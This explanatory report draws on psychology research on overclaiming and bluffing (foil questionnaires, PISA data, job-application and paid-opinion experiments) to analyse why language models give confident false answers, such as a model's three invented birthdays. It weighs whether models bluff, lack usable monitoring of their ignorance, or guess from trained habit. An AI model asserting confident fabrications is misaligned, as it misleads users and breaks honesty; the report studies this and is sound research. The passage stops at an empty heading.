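# What research on human overclaiming teaches about language model confabulation

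## What are overclaiming, bluffing and confabulation, and how can they be told apart?

Overclaiming means claiming knowledge that one does not have. Psychologists usually measure it with foils, which are invented items placed among real ones. The term goes back to a 1972 consumer survey in which researchers asked people how familiar they were with items that did not exist. Similarly, large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often give confident, specific and false answers to questions that go beyond what they have learned.

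Two cases show the likeness. In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) asked students to rate names and terms from 0 (never heard of it) to 6 (know it very well). Suppose a student gives a 4 to a term that the psychologists made up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. The prompt included the instruction "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." On three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

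The student could have circled 0, and the model could have replied that it did not know. But an observer cannot tell from the false claim alone why the student or the model made it. The student may have wanted to look well read, or the term may have seemed familiar.

Bluffing is narrower than overclaiming. A bluffer answers as if he knew, despite some sign that he doesn't, because he can gain by answering. An exam candidate is bluffing if he writes down a plausible date knowing it is a guess, but not if he misremembers the date and believes his answer. The two scripts may look identical to the examiner. Confabulation means producing a specific false answer to fill a gap in knowledge, and as used here the term implies nothing about intent. Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know".

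Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. For example, when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of those days.

### Why "confabulation" and not "hallucination"

Most people call a model's false answers hallucinations. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) object in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that in psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", which clinicians use to mean producing false details without recognising them as false and without intending to deceive.

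If the clinical sense of "confabulation" implies an unaware speaker, then applying it to a model's answer assumes from the start that the model had no sign of its ignorance. *Confabulation* (2024) also points out that both words are human analogies borrowed from psychiatry. A looser usage avoids most of these problems. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), "provoked confabulation" means that a person is asked a question he cannot answer and answers anyway. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* likewise locates the similarity between people and models in observable behaviour and treats the mechanisms as quite different.

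Some technical papers define confabulation more narrowly, but in conflicting ways. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves the word for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Its example is a model that, given the same instructions, sometimes names the correct target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve it for confident errors that no rewording, change of instruction or change of sampling settings corrects. By that definition, the sotorasib error is not a confabulation, because the model sometimes gives the right answer. Confabulation rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

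### Monitoring and control

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, give a simple model of how people decide whether to answer a question. A person retrieves a best candidate answer from memory and estimates the probability that it is right, a step called monitoring. In the next step, called control, the person gives the answer only if that probability is above a threshold. The threshold depends on the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one.

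Either step can fail while the other works. Koriat and Goldsmith describe an eyewitness who remembers very little but can tell exactly which details to trust. If she may skip questions, everything she says will be correct. A witness who is equally sure of everything gains nothing from being allowed to skip questions, because she has no basis for choosing which ones to skip. Worse, a person may feel more sure of some answers than others when her confidence is unrelated to whether they are correct. Koriat and Goldsmith simulated this with a rememberer whose candidate answers were right half the time. Raising the confidence threshold for answering reduced the number of correct answers and left accuracy at 50%.

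When control fails, the person senses that the answer may be wrong but gives it anyway, either because their threshold for answering is very low or because their doubt doesn't affect the decision.

Good calibration does not guarantee useful monitoring. Someone who gives every answer a 50% chance of being right, and is right half the time, is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which answers to withhold. To do that, they would need to be more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, which psychologists call resolution.

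### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions based on noisy evidence, quantifies a similar distinction. Applied to a questionnaire, it assumes that every item feels familiar to some degree. Real items feel more familiar on average, but the ranges overlap, so an obscure real term may feel less familiar than a well-made foil. The respondent claims to know an item whenever its familiarity passes a threshold.

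The calculation needs two figures. The hit rate, H, is the share of real items that the respondent claims to know. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of foils. The function z turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, in standard deviations: z(.50) is 0, and z(.84) is about 1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average familiarity of real items and that of foils. When d′ is zero, the respondent cannot tell real items from foils. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A respondent with a positive c is cautious, because an item must be more familiar than the midpoint before they claim to know it.

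In the first study by Paulhus and colleagues, students claimed at least some familiarity with 44% of the real items and 25% of the foils. From the normal curve, z(.44) is about −0.15 and z(.25) is about −0.67, so d′ ≈ −0.15 + 0.67 = 0.52 and c ≈ −½(−0.15 − 0.67) = +0.41.

These students count as cautious by the second number, c, even though they claimed to know a quarter of the things that did not exist, because they also passed over more than half of the real items. The criterion describes a general readiness to claim, and someone with low sensitivity will make false claims even with a strict criterion. A group that claimed 75% of the real items and 56% of the foils would also have a d′ of 0.52, but its c would be −0.41. On a test with equal numbers of real items and foils, both groups would get 59.5% right.

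These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, because they come from group averages at a single cut-off, where any rating above 0 counts as a claim. Paulhus and colleagues calculated the two indexes for each student at six cut-offs and averaged the results.

In this report, a positive c always means caution about claiming, but its meaning differs in some other papers. Overclaiming researchers often reverse the sign so that a high score means more overclaiming, as *A Brief Guide to Scoring an Overclaiming Questionnaire* explains. With the sign reversed, the +0.41 would appear as −0.41. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should, keeps the standard formula but counts abstaining as the response, so a positive c there means a leaning towards acting.

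Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, point out that a model may give a false answer because it lacks the knowledge or because its threshold for asserting things is too low. A single accuracy score does not distinguish between these causes. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found a similar problem when they tested whether models called an external tool when they should. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, scored 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

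The formulas suit yes-or-no claims about items the researcher has chosen. But to answer an open question, such as one about a birthday, the speaker first generates a candidate answer and then decides whether to give it. Koriat and Goldsmith argue that the standard method does not properly apply to such questions, so they measured confidence separately.

### Three explanations

The model may have been bluffing when it gave the date. In that case, its monitoring worked and some sign marked the date as a guess, but the model gave it anyway because answering is rewarded. The cause may instead have been metacognitive failure, a failure of monitoring in which the model came up with a date and had no usable sign that it was wrong.

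The remaining candidate is learned guessing, a habit of answering that past rewards have shaped and that involves no choice to deceive at the moment of answering. A pupil whose teachers always gave marks for trying may fill every blank without thinking. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in exams, and they blame grading that rewards a guess over an admission of ignorance. Their argument does not require bluffing in the strict sense, because rewards can build the habit without any decision to mislead.

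The explanations can also be true together. A habit of guessing can occur with good monitoring that goes unused, or with no monitoring at all. Four tests help to separate the explanations, because each one predicts different results.

| Test | Bluffing | Metacognitive failure | Learned guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the claim rate fall when false claims cost something? | Yes, and doubtful claims go first | Little, or true and false claims fall alike | Only if past rewards taught a response to such costs |
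| Is there a separate sign of ignorance at the moment of the claim? | Yes, and the speaker can use it | No usable one | Possibly, without effect on the answer |
| Does a change move the criterion or the sensitivity? | Incentives move the criterion | Better monitoring raises sensitivity | New rewards move the criterion |
| Does the answer change when the question stops presupposing that the thing exists? | Usually | Often not | It may, if the new wording triggers a different habit |

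### Why no single test settles it

An obvious way to test for bluffing is to make false claims riskier. Paulhus and colleagues found that students overclaimed less after a warning that some items did not exist, and more when asked to make a good impression. These results do not prove that the students were pretending, because people who are trying to be accurate also respond to risk. In earlier experiments that Koriat and Goldsmith review, participants earned money for each correct answer. Under the mild rule an error cost as much as a correct answer earned, and under the harsh rule a single error wiped out all winnings. The harsh rule raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points and cut the number of correct answers by about 13 points. A quarter of the people under it made no errors. Participants under the harsh rule needed more confidence before they would answer, but nothing suggests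 that those under the mild rule were lying.

Even a system without a mind can respond to payoffs. In *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts*, a simulated agent that learned from rewards also adjusted its decision criteria. Insensitivity to payoffs is no more conclusive, since a bluffer who expects nobody to check will keep bluffing. It is more informative to see whether false claims disappear faster than true ones. If they do, some information about ignorance is affecting the decision.

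The search for a separate sign tries to find that information directly. In a person, the sign might be low confidence stated in private. In a model, it might be a pattern in the internal activations, the numbers the network computes while producing its answer. Kim and colleagues compared existing detection methods and found that, for errors that no rewording corrects, internal signals were more informative than anything in the output. This makes it harder to claim that nothing inside a model marks a false answer. But a signal that researchers can extract may play no part in the model's choice of words, just as a doctor can measure a fever in a patient who feels fine. The three birthdays have the same weakness as evidence. Anyone who repeats the question can see that the model has no settled answer, but this does not show that the model could use that fact within a single reply. Failing to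 find a sign also proves little, because a better method might find one.

If pressure to impress changes only the criterion (c) in a signal detection analysis, it may have changed either the respondent's policy or their sense of what is familiar. Witt, Taylor and colleagues show why in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*. They simulated observers who judged lines of 5 and 7 centimetres and called a line long if it looked longer than 6. Then they added the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which small tails at the ends make a line look longer or shorter. The illusion changed how long the lines looked but not the observers' rule, yet it shifted c and left d′, the measure of sensitivity, unchanged.

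Familiarity could work in the same way. If something makes every term on a list feel slightly better known, claims to know real items and foils rise together and c falls, even though the respondent is reporting honestly. In models, the criterion also reflects any bias toward one answer word. Dong and colleagues checked for this by reversing their questions so that "No" meant act. In four of the 16 models they tested, most of the apparent caution was a bias toward the word "No". The other twelve stayed cautious after the correction.

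The wording of a question can itself mislead. *What is the capital of Norlandia?*, a question from *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), presupposes that Norlandia exists, and a speaker may name a capital without checking that it does. People do this too. Kim and colleagues use the example of asking how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. Asking whether there is a country called Norlandia removes the presupposition. If the speaker now says no, they could have used the relevant knowledge when answering the first question.

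A changed answer to the neutral question does not show whether the model was using what it knew when it gave the false answer. A bluffer would change the answer, but so would someone who had merely read the first question carelessly. The neutral question also hints that the country may not exist, so it is not quite equivalent to the original. Kim and colleagues allow only rewordings that add no such hint, and they note that a larger set of rewordings can always recover more correct answers. The test also does not apply to the birthday question, which has no false premise because Kalai certainly has a birthday.

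Results are stronger evidence when several tests agree on the same items. If a speaker shows independent signs of doubt about certain answers, and stops giving those answers when errors are penalized more heavily, then the speaker was monitoring those items and using that monitoring to control what to say. This rules out metacognitive failure for those items. Bluffing and learned guessing are both still possible, because a well-trained habit can use the same signs and respond to the same penalties. Telling them apart requires evidence of a choice at the moment of answering. Questioning a person can provide some evidence of this, though the reply may be unreliable, but a model's account of its own motives is itself a product of the training that shaped its answers.

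## How is overclaiming measured in people, and what does the score mean?

Psychologists mostly measure overclaiming with the Over-Claiming Questionnaire, a set of 150 names and terms collected by Paulhus and colleagues. It has ten categories, such as fine arts, life sciences and consumer products, each with twelve real items and three foils. The real items come largely from *Cultural Literacy* (1988), in which E. D. Hirsch listed some 4,600 things he thought an educated American should recognise. *Measuring cognitive ability with the overclaiming technique* (Paulhus and Harms, 2004) includes a sample page, where the three foils "cholarine", "ultralipid" and "plates of parallax" appear among real terms such as asteroid, photon and plate tectonics.

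Respondents rate every item from 0 to 6. There is no time limit, but none of the students Paulhus and Harms tested took longer than 15 minutes. Each respondent gets an accuracy score, d′, and a bias score, c with its sign reversed, so a high bias score means the person claims things readily.

### Why the real items count too

Earlier researchers counted how many foils a person claims. Paulhus and colleagues rejected this simpler measure mainly because people who claim many real items often claim many foils too, so the count mixes overclaiming with honest reports of knowledge. The count also discards the answers to the 120 real items, which someone who inflates his knowledge should overrate as well, and a score from 30 answers is less reliable than one from 150.

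Using all the items does not remove that problem entirely. Suppose Anna claims 90% of the real items, Ben claims 40%, and each claims 30% of the foils. The formula gives Anna a bias score of +0.38 and Ben one of −0.39, although they claimed the same number of things that do not exist. If Anna really knows 90% of the real items, she has exaggerated no more than Ben. This is why it matters that Paulhus and colleagues hold accuracy constant when they use bias to predict something else. As a simpler substitute, they suggest using the share of foils claimed while holding the share of real items claimed constant. In one of their studies, this raised the link between foil claims and self-esteem from .17 to .26.

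The readiness to claim appears to be fairly general. In a pilot study with 44 students, those who claimed readily in one category tended to do so in the others. The pattern stayed the same when the researchers reversed the rating scale for one category, so the students were not simply favouring high numbers. When the students filled in the questionnaire again eight weeks later, their bias scores correlated .80 with their first ones.

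### Who gets a high bias score?

In the first of their main studies, Paulhus and colleagues tested 137 psychology students at a Canadian university. The students took a 12-minute IQ test and filled in several personality questionnaires. They also met in groups of four or five strangers for 20 minutes a week over seven weeks, and afterwards rated themselves and one another.

The table gives standardised regression coefficients (β). Each is the change in a measure, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in accuracy or bias when the other score stays constant.

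| Measure | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| IQ test | .52 | .17 |
| Narcissism | −.15 | .35 |
| Self-deceptive enhancement | .11 | .30 |
| Impression management | −.15 | −.15 |
| Rating one's own intelligence above one's IQ result | .13 | .25 |

The accuracy score works well as a rough ability test. Paulhus and Harms found that it predicted performance on the verbal items of the IQ test (.60) much better than on the non-verbal ones (.32), as one would expect from a measure of cultural vocabulary.

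Bias correlated with narcissism and with self-deceptive enhancement, a scale that measures how much people exaggerate their good qualities and believe the exaggeration. Students with high bias scores also seemed like braggarts to the other members of their group (.35). But bias did not reliably correlate with impression management, a scale that measures how much people try to look good to an audience. Paulhus and colleagues concluded that under ordinary conditions overclaiming is mainly self-deception rather than an attempt to impress others.

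There are two reasons to be careful with this conclusion. First, the impression management scale mostly measures whether people present themselves as morally good, as Paulhus and colleagues note. A student who wants to seem clever but doesn't care about seeming moral could therefore fake familiarity with cholarine and still score low on the scale. Second, Paulhus and colleagues kept the foils that helped to separate narcissists from other people, so the questionnaire's link with narcissism may be partly a product of how they built it.

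### Three invented terms in mathematics

The largest body of data comes from PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds. In 2012 it asked pupils how well they knew 16 mathematical terms, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well, understand the concept". Three of the terms were foils: "proper number", "subjunctive scaling" and "declarative fraction". *Bullshitters. Who Are They and What Do We Know about Their Lives?* (Jerrim, Parker and Shure, 2019) analysed the answers of 40,550 pupils in nine English-speaking countries. It left out other languages because a translated foil might sound more or less plausible than the original.

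Their score uses only the three foils. They could do this because PISA also tests the pupils, so they could compare pupils of equal measured ability. The table shows the results in standard deviations. The averages compare countries, and the gaps compare groups within a country.

| Country | Average score | Boys minus girls | Best-off minus worst-off quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
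| United States | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Australia | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| New Zealand | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| England | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Ireland | −0.26 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Northern Ireland | −0.27 | 0.35 | – |
| Scotland | −0.43 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Wales | – | 0.42 | 0.36 |

Boys overclaimed more than girls in every country, and pupils from well-off families overclaimed more than poorer ones wherever Jerrim and colleagues could make the comparison. Immigrants scored higher than natives everywhere except in the United States. Wales has no average because its pupils' answers to the three foils did not fit the statistical model shared by the other countries.

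Pupils who claimed the foils were also more confident. Jerrim and colleagues found that 68% of pupils in the top quarter of overclaiming scores felt confident that they could work out a car's petrol consumption, compared with 40% in the bottom quarter. The gap was still 19 percentage points among pupils in the same school with the same test results and background. High scorers were also more likely to describe themselves as persevering. The journal version, *Overclaiming. An international investigation using PISA data* (Jerrim, Parker and Shure, 2023), reports the same main findings.

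We can't work out from standard deviations how many people claim to know such terms, but a much smaller study gives an idea. Keller, Bieleke and colleagues (2021), in *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits*, gave a similar list to 168 people in Germany, most of them students. Of these, 64% claimed some knowledge of at least one of three invented terms. Most of these claims were weak. The median respondent's average rating was 1.33 on a scale from 1 to 5, which means a 2 for one invented term and a 1, "not at all familiar", for the other two.

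One of the PISA foils, "proper number", worked poorly. Able pupils were especially likely to claim they knew it, and Jerrim and colleagues suspect that they confused it with "real number", a genuine mathematical term. In Ireland, the top quarter of pupils in mathematics scored 0.87 standard deviations above the bottom quarter on the overclaiming scale. When the researchers adjusted for the unusual responses to this item, the gap shrank to 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant. They therefore left the comparison by ability out of their main results. The gap between rich and poor pupils also shrank in several countries, by around 0.2 in Scotland and New Zealand, but did not disappear.

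This affects more than one bad item. If a pupil ticks "proper number" because he has heard of real numbers, his knowledge has led him to make a false claim that a pupil who had learned no algebra would not make.

### Carelessness

In *Does the Over-Claiming Questionnaire measure over-claiming?*, Ludeke and Makransky (2016) gave the questionnaire to 704 adults and checked it against the kind of evidence Paulhus and colleagues had used. They compared participants' descriptions of their own personalities with descriptions by people who knew them, and participants' estimates of their own ability with their test results. The bias scores were unrelated to either kind of exaggeration or to self-deceptive enhancement. One version of the score was modestly related to narcissism.

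This result is hard to dismiss because the sample was large. The margin of error for a correlation is about ±.07 with 704 people, compared with about ±.17 with 137 students, so a link as strong as the .25 in the Canadian study would have shown up clearly in the larger sample. But the two samples also included different kinds of people, and the score may work better among students, who have more reason to care about looking well read.

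The bias scores did track careless responding, consistently and sometimes strongly. This is unsurprising given how the questionnaire is scored. If someone fills in the ratings at random, so that every number from 0 to 6 is equally likely, his d′ and c both average zero over the six cut-offs. Ordinary respondents are more cautious and have a c well above zero. The group averages from the Canadian students gave a c of about +0.41 even at the most lenient cut-off, and c can only rise at the stricter ones. The random respondent's lower c therefore makes him look like a keen overclaimer, although he has not read the items.

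Ludeke and Makransky statistically controlled for carelessness, but this did very little to reveal the expected links. It should have revealed them if overclaiming scores were a sound measure of self-enhancement and carelessness only added noise.

Jerrim and colleagues had the same worry about the PISA pupils. They found that pupils in every quarter of the overclaiming scale reported about the same effort on the test, 7.6 out of 10, and about 80% in each quarter said they had not skipped a day of school in the previous two weeks. This is good evidence that the high scorers were not ticking the top box for everything, because then they would also have reported top effort and a lot of truancy. It is weaker evidence that pupils' attention did not lapse during one dull list of terms.

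### Manipulation, risk and half-knowledge

Keller and colleagues tested whether people who claim to know foils are more manipulative and more willing to take risks, as one might expect if they are bluffing. They argued that a link with Machiavellianism, a disposition to manipulate others, would suggest that people overclaim to influence the questioner. They also reasoned that claiming knowledge one lacks is risky, since somebody may check.

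The results supported neither idea. Overclaiming's correlations with Machiavellianism, psychopathy and narcissism were all between −.07 and .07. Overclaiming also did not correlate with people's stated willingness to take risks or with their behaviour in three games played for money. In one game, each pump of a virtual balloon earned more money until the balloon burst. Unlike the PISA study, this study found no difference in overclaiming between men and women.

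The study could reliably detect only correlations of about .21 or more. It would probably have missed one as small as the .12 between narcissism and overclaiming, which Keller and colleagues mention from an earlier online study of more than 1,500 people. Participants also had nothing at stake when they made false claims. A person who bluffs in a job interview may well like taking risks, but ticking a box in an anonymous survey isn't risky. The results therefore count against the idea that manipulative or daring people are the ones who claim foils in questionnaires, but they don't show who bluffs when there is something to gain.

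Overclaiming correlated with confidence in solving mathematical problems (.30) and with claims to know the real terms on the list (.31). The correlation with real terms has at least two possible explanations. People who know more mathematics may find the made-up terms more familiar, or some people may give higher familiarity ratings whatever the term. The researchers did not test participants' knowledge of mathematics, so they could not separate the two explanations.

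Several researchers have suggested that knowledge itself leads people to claim foils. In *Openness to (reporting) experiences that we never had*, Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues (2017) draw on six samples and a meta-analysis to argue that people who like to explore ideas and the arts pick up a great deal of knowledge, and that overclaiming is a by-product. Someone who has read about a subject for years has seen thousands of names only once, and a well-made foil resembles many of them. Paulhus and colleagues had suggested that "cholarine" may attract people who have heard of chlorine, and that some may take it for a typing error. They also reported early evidence from their laboratory that a general memory bias, separate from narcissism, contributes to the scores.

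Goecke, Steger and colleagues (2020) tested the rival accounts in *Testing Competing Claims About Overclaiming*, which is one of the studies that found little or no overlap between overclaiming and self-enhancement. Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues (2019) list unconscious self-enhancement, deliberate impression management, careless responding and genuine knowledge as possible explanations in a conference paper, *What does overclaiming represent?*, and conclude that the answer depends.

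On balance, the evidence that overclaiming reflects self-enhancement has weakened since 2003. Studies find a small link with narcissism or none, and the link is strongest in work by the group that designed the questionnaire. The link with confidence has held up better, appearing in both PISA and the German study, but it can be explained at least as well by people finding the foils familiar as by people wanting to impress.

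### Questions about events that never happened

A respondent who gives "plates of parallax" a 3 falsely claims only some familiarity with the term, without saying what it means. A language model that invents a birthday goes further by making up content, as does a student who describes a battle that never happened.

*Complementary Indicators of Knowledge Purporting and Their Validity* comes closer to this. "Knowledge purporting" is the broader disposition to pass oneself off as knowing things. In the study, 301 people took a standard overclaiming questionnaire and were also asked questions about fictional things, such as made-up historical events. A third measure compared how much people said they knew with the knowledge they could produce.

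If all three measures captured one disposition, the same people should have scored high on each, but the measures agreed only modestly. Much of the variation in scores came from the method used, and the measures correlated differently with respondents' other characteristics. The study concludes that a general tendency may exist, but that methods matter "more than they should."

People who overclaim on one task might not do so on the other. Familiarity is enough for a rating, but a question about an invented treaty calls for an answer and presupposes that the treaty existed, so a cooperative respondent may guess to be helpful. Someone with a vague memory and little imagination could score high on the questionnaire and leave the fictional questions blank, while a fluent guesser might score low on the questionnaire and still answer them.

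This limits what we can learn about language models from the questionnaire. Even in people, findings about who rates foils as familiar may not apply to who produces false answers. Tests of models call for the same caution, because asking a model whether it has heard of an invented person is a different task from asking it for that person's biography.

### What a score can show about one person

A person who claims to know a foil has reported familiarity with something nobody could have learned about, so unusual expertise can't explain the claim. Ordinary self-reports don't provide evidence this firm, because a person who says she understands quantum mechanics might be right.

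The number of foils a person claims is a noisy measure of their tendency to overclaim, especially on short lists. Someone with a one-in-four chance of claiming any given foil will claim none on a three-foil list, like the one in PISA, 42% of the time, and so appear not to overclaim at all. On a list with 30 foils, the same person will usually claim between 3 and 12. A list that long can separate extreme respondents, but two people with moderately different scores may have the same underlying tendency.

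A longer list would make the scores less noisy, but it wouldn't show what causes them. The bias scores were stable over eight weeks, but a poor memory for names, a habit of rushing through forms and a generous way of using rating scales are stable too, so stability doesn't identify the cause. Personality is not a reliable guide either. Even if we treat the .35 association between bias and narcissism in the Canadian study as a simple correlation, the more narcissistic of two randomly chosen students would have the higher bias score only about 61% of the time.

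We would learn more about why a particular student gave "cholarine" a 4 by asking her what it is. If she says it disinfects swimming pools, she has probably misread the word as "chlorine".

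## Do people who overclaim believe what they say?

Experiments get closer to an answer than questionnaire scores do, because researchers can change one thing about the situation and see whether overclaiming changes too. If people are pretending, they should claim more when a claim could benefit them and less when they might be caught. If they are sincerely mistaken, they should claim more when something makes them feel knowledgeable, even if there is nobody to impress.

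### Warnings and requests to impress

Two experiments by Paulhus and colleagues provide evidence for pretence. In one, 239 students rated 90 items. A bold line on the cover sheet warned a randomly chosen group that some items did not exist, while the others read that some items were very difficult. The warned students had lower bias scores (β = .19), a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations if the two groups were about the same size.

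The true effect may be smaller. In the warned group, the researchers analysed only the students who had noticed the warning, and they had no equivalent way to filter the other group. Students who notice a line on a cover sheet are probably more careful, and careless answering raises the bias score. A warning also makes honest students more careful, which would lower their scores too.

In the other experiment, 76 students took part in a class exercise on faking questionnaires. They rated 30 items honestly and then rated a second set while trying to make the best impression they could. Their answers were anonymous, and they all knew that some items did not exist. Bias scores were higher the second time by about half a standard deviation of the individual changes (t = 4.5). The honest version always came first, but in earlier research, repeating a questionnaire shifted people's answers by only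 about 0.15 standard deviations.

This shows that people can claim more when they want to, but not how often they do so without being told to. In both experiments, the more narcissistic students overclaimed more under every instruction. Paulhus and colleagues took this as support for their view that overclaiming is mainly self-deception, though they accepted that the shifts between instructions showed some control.

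### Claims that could win a job

Job applicants already have a reason to exaggerate, so experimenters don't need to give them one. Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues (2019), in *Liar! Liar! (when Stakes are Higher)*, studied applicants using expectancy theory, a theory of motivation which holds that people fake when they want an outcome, think faking will help them get it, and feel able to fake convincingly. Dunlop and colleagues expected overclaiming to indicate faking mainly when the applicant wants the job and the claimed knowledge seems relevant to it.

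The theory offered an explanation for the conflicting results of two earlier experiments. In one, students filled in an academic overclaiming questionnaire as part of a pretend university application, and overclaiming was linked to faking. In the other, the questionnaire was also academic but the pretend application was for a retail job, and the two were hardly linked. According to the theory, the retail applicants had little reason to overclaim because knowing about literature would not help them much in getting the job.

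Dunlop and colleagues first tested 519 people who had applied to be firefighters in Western Australia. The list of terms covered firefighting, personnel management and tools, with foils such as "square-sided drill" and "Jackson pulley". Applicants who overclaimed more also scored higher on a scale of implausible virtues (.24) and chose the most flattering answers on a personality questionnaire more often (.23). Interviewers also noticed more self-promotion and flattery from them (.21), although only about a quarter of the applicants reached the interview.

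These correlations are weak, and they shrink to .18, .11 and .19 if we count only the foils. Part of the link therefore came from claims to know real tools, which many applicants presumably did know. The study also did not test the same people when no job was at stake.

The second study made that comparison by having 252 adults answer twice, once honestly and once as if applying for a job as a graduate accounts clerk. Both times they rated two lists. One covered workplace terms and software, with foils such as "solvency matrices" and "Mozilla Lightstream". The other covered topics from the original questionnaire that had little to do with the job.

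The third study used a real reward. Dunlop and colleagues recruited 500 online workers for what looked like ordinary personality research, which included rating political terms. Three weeks later, they invited the 404 who had passed the attention checks and could be contacted again to apply for an unusually well-paid task for people who knew about politics. Applicants rated the same terms again, and 259 went on to complete the task.

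The table shows how far the criterion, c, fell when people were applying for something. A lower c means they claimed terms more readily. The last column shows what each shift would mean for a person who would otherwise claim 25% of the foils, if their sensitivity stayed the same.

| Comparison with honest or research conditions | Fall in c | Effect size (d) | Foils claimed, up from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
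| Imagined application, relevant terms | 0.62 | 0.75 | 48% |
| Imagined application, irrelevant terms | 0.27 | 0.43 | 34% |
| Real application, relevant terms | 0.12 | 0.38 | 29% |

As the theory predicts, people exaggerated more about relevant knowledge. The effect was much smaller when the application was real, perhaps because people imagining an application know that the researchers expect them to fake and that faking will have no consequences. The online workers had also passed attention checks, and few of them claimed to know the foils at either stage.

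Another result from the accounts clerk study is more relevant to belief. Dunlop and colleagues measured how much each person's answers to a personality questionnaire improved when they imagined applying for the job. This improvement correlated .39 with overclaiming on the relevant list during the imagined application, but −.02 with overclaiming on the same list under honest instructions. Ordinary overclaiming is therefore probably not a milder form of faking, because the people who did it when asked to be honest didn't fake more when they had a reason to.

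### Paid to have an opinion

The well-paid task in the third study was also a test of bluffing. Participants saw eight political proposals. For each one, they could say whether they were for or against it and give their reasons, or say that they did not know enough to answer. They earned at least $2, plus $1 for every opinion, so each admission of ignorance cost them a dollar. They were told to give well-informed opinions and not to look anything up.

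One proposal, for "comprehensive sortition oversight", was nonsense. Of the 259 participants, who were paid by opinion, 27% gave an opinion on it. In a pilot study that paid 30 people a flat fee of $8, 5% did. The four obscure but genuine proposals showed the same pattern. For example, 36% of the paid-by-opinion group gave an opinion on whether syndicalism was undermining American democracy, compared with 3% of the pilot group.

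The pilot was small, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance. Being paid for each opinion didn't teach participants what syndicalism is, so many of those who answered must have had some sense that they could have skipped the question. This is closer to bluffing than anything in the questionnaire studies, because participants had to write out their reasons and were explicitly allowed to say they didn't know.

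People who had overclaimed more in their applications were more likely to give an opinion on the nonsense proposal, even when Dunlop and colleagues held constant how much they had overclaimed in the original research survey. People whose application bias score was half a point higher had nearly double the odds of giving an opinion. Participants who were better at telling real political terms from foils were less likely to give one. This counts against the possibility that well-informed people were reading some meaning into the proposal because sortition, choosing officials by lot, is a real idea.

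People who believed that their knowledge score would affect whether they got the work also overclaimed more when applying. Confidence that they could score well made no clear difference after controlling for their earlier overclaiming. Judges rated heavy overclaimers' opinions on the four obscure proposals about as highly as anyone else's.

### Feeling like an expert

The evidence for sincere error comes largely from experiments that change how knowledgeable people feel. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning first asked 100 people how much they knew about personal finance in general and how well they knew 15 financial terms, three of which were invented ("pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit"). People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, regardless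 of how much they actually knew about finance.

People who thought they knew a lot about biology, philosophy or literature overclaimed in that particular subject. Fradera (2015) reports in *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do* that this held even after the researchers allowed for how knowledgeable people thought they were in general. We would expect a boastful person to overclaim in every subject.

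Atir and colleagues attribute overclaiming to a feeling of knowing, a general sense of having come across something before. The invented word "meta-toxin" seems familiar to someone who knows words like "metabolic" and believes that they know biology, even though they have no memory of the word itself.

To test whether the self-declared experts were showing off, the researchers warned 49 participants that some of the terms were fictitious. Anyone showing off would then have a reason to be careful, because spotting the fakes would be more impressive than claiming to know them. The warned participants chose "never heard of it" more often, but the self-declared experts among them still overclaimed more than the rest, by about as much as without a warning. The researchers took this as evidence against impression management.

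The margin of error for a correlation among 49 people is almost ±.3, so the warning could have weakened the link substantially without the study detecting it. Paulhus and colleagues also detected no change with narcissism in a larger sample, which makes the result more believable, but neither study proves that the link stayed the same.

The last experiment manipulated perceived expertise directly. Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* reports that researchers randomly assigned participants to take an easy quiz on famous American cities, a hard quiz on obscure places, or no quiz. Those who took the easy quiz were more confident in their knowledge of geography than the other groups, and more likely to claim to know places that do not exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. All three groups recognised real places such as Philadelphia.

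People were randomly assigned to the easy quiz, so boastful personalities can't explain the difference. Claiming to know Cashmere earned nothing in any group, so a reward can't explain it either. People who had just done well may still have wanted to keep up the good impression, so the experiment would be more convincing if they had lost money by overclaiming.

### When an introductory course makes things worse

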